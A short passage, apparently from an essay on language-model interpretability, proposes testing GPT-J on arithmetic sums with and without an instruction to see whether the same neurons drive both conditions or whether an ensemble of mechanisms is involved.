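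GPT-J is a good model for a first comparison because both teams have already studied it. Researchers could give it the same sums with and without the instruction and apply both methods of analysis to the same neurons. If the same neurons mattered in both conditions but were less active without the instruction, GPT-J would probably have one mechanism that it uses unreliably. If different neurons mattered, that would support Kantamneni and Tegmark's suggestion of an ensemble.
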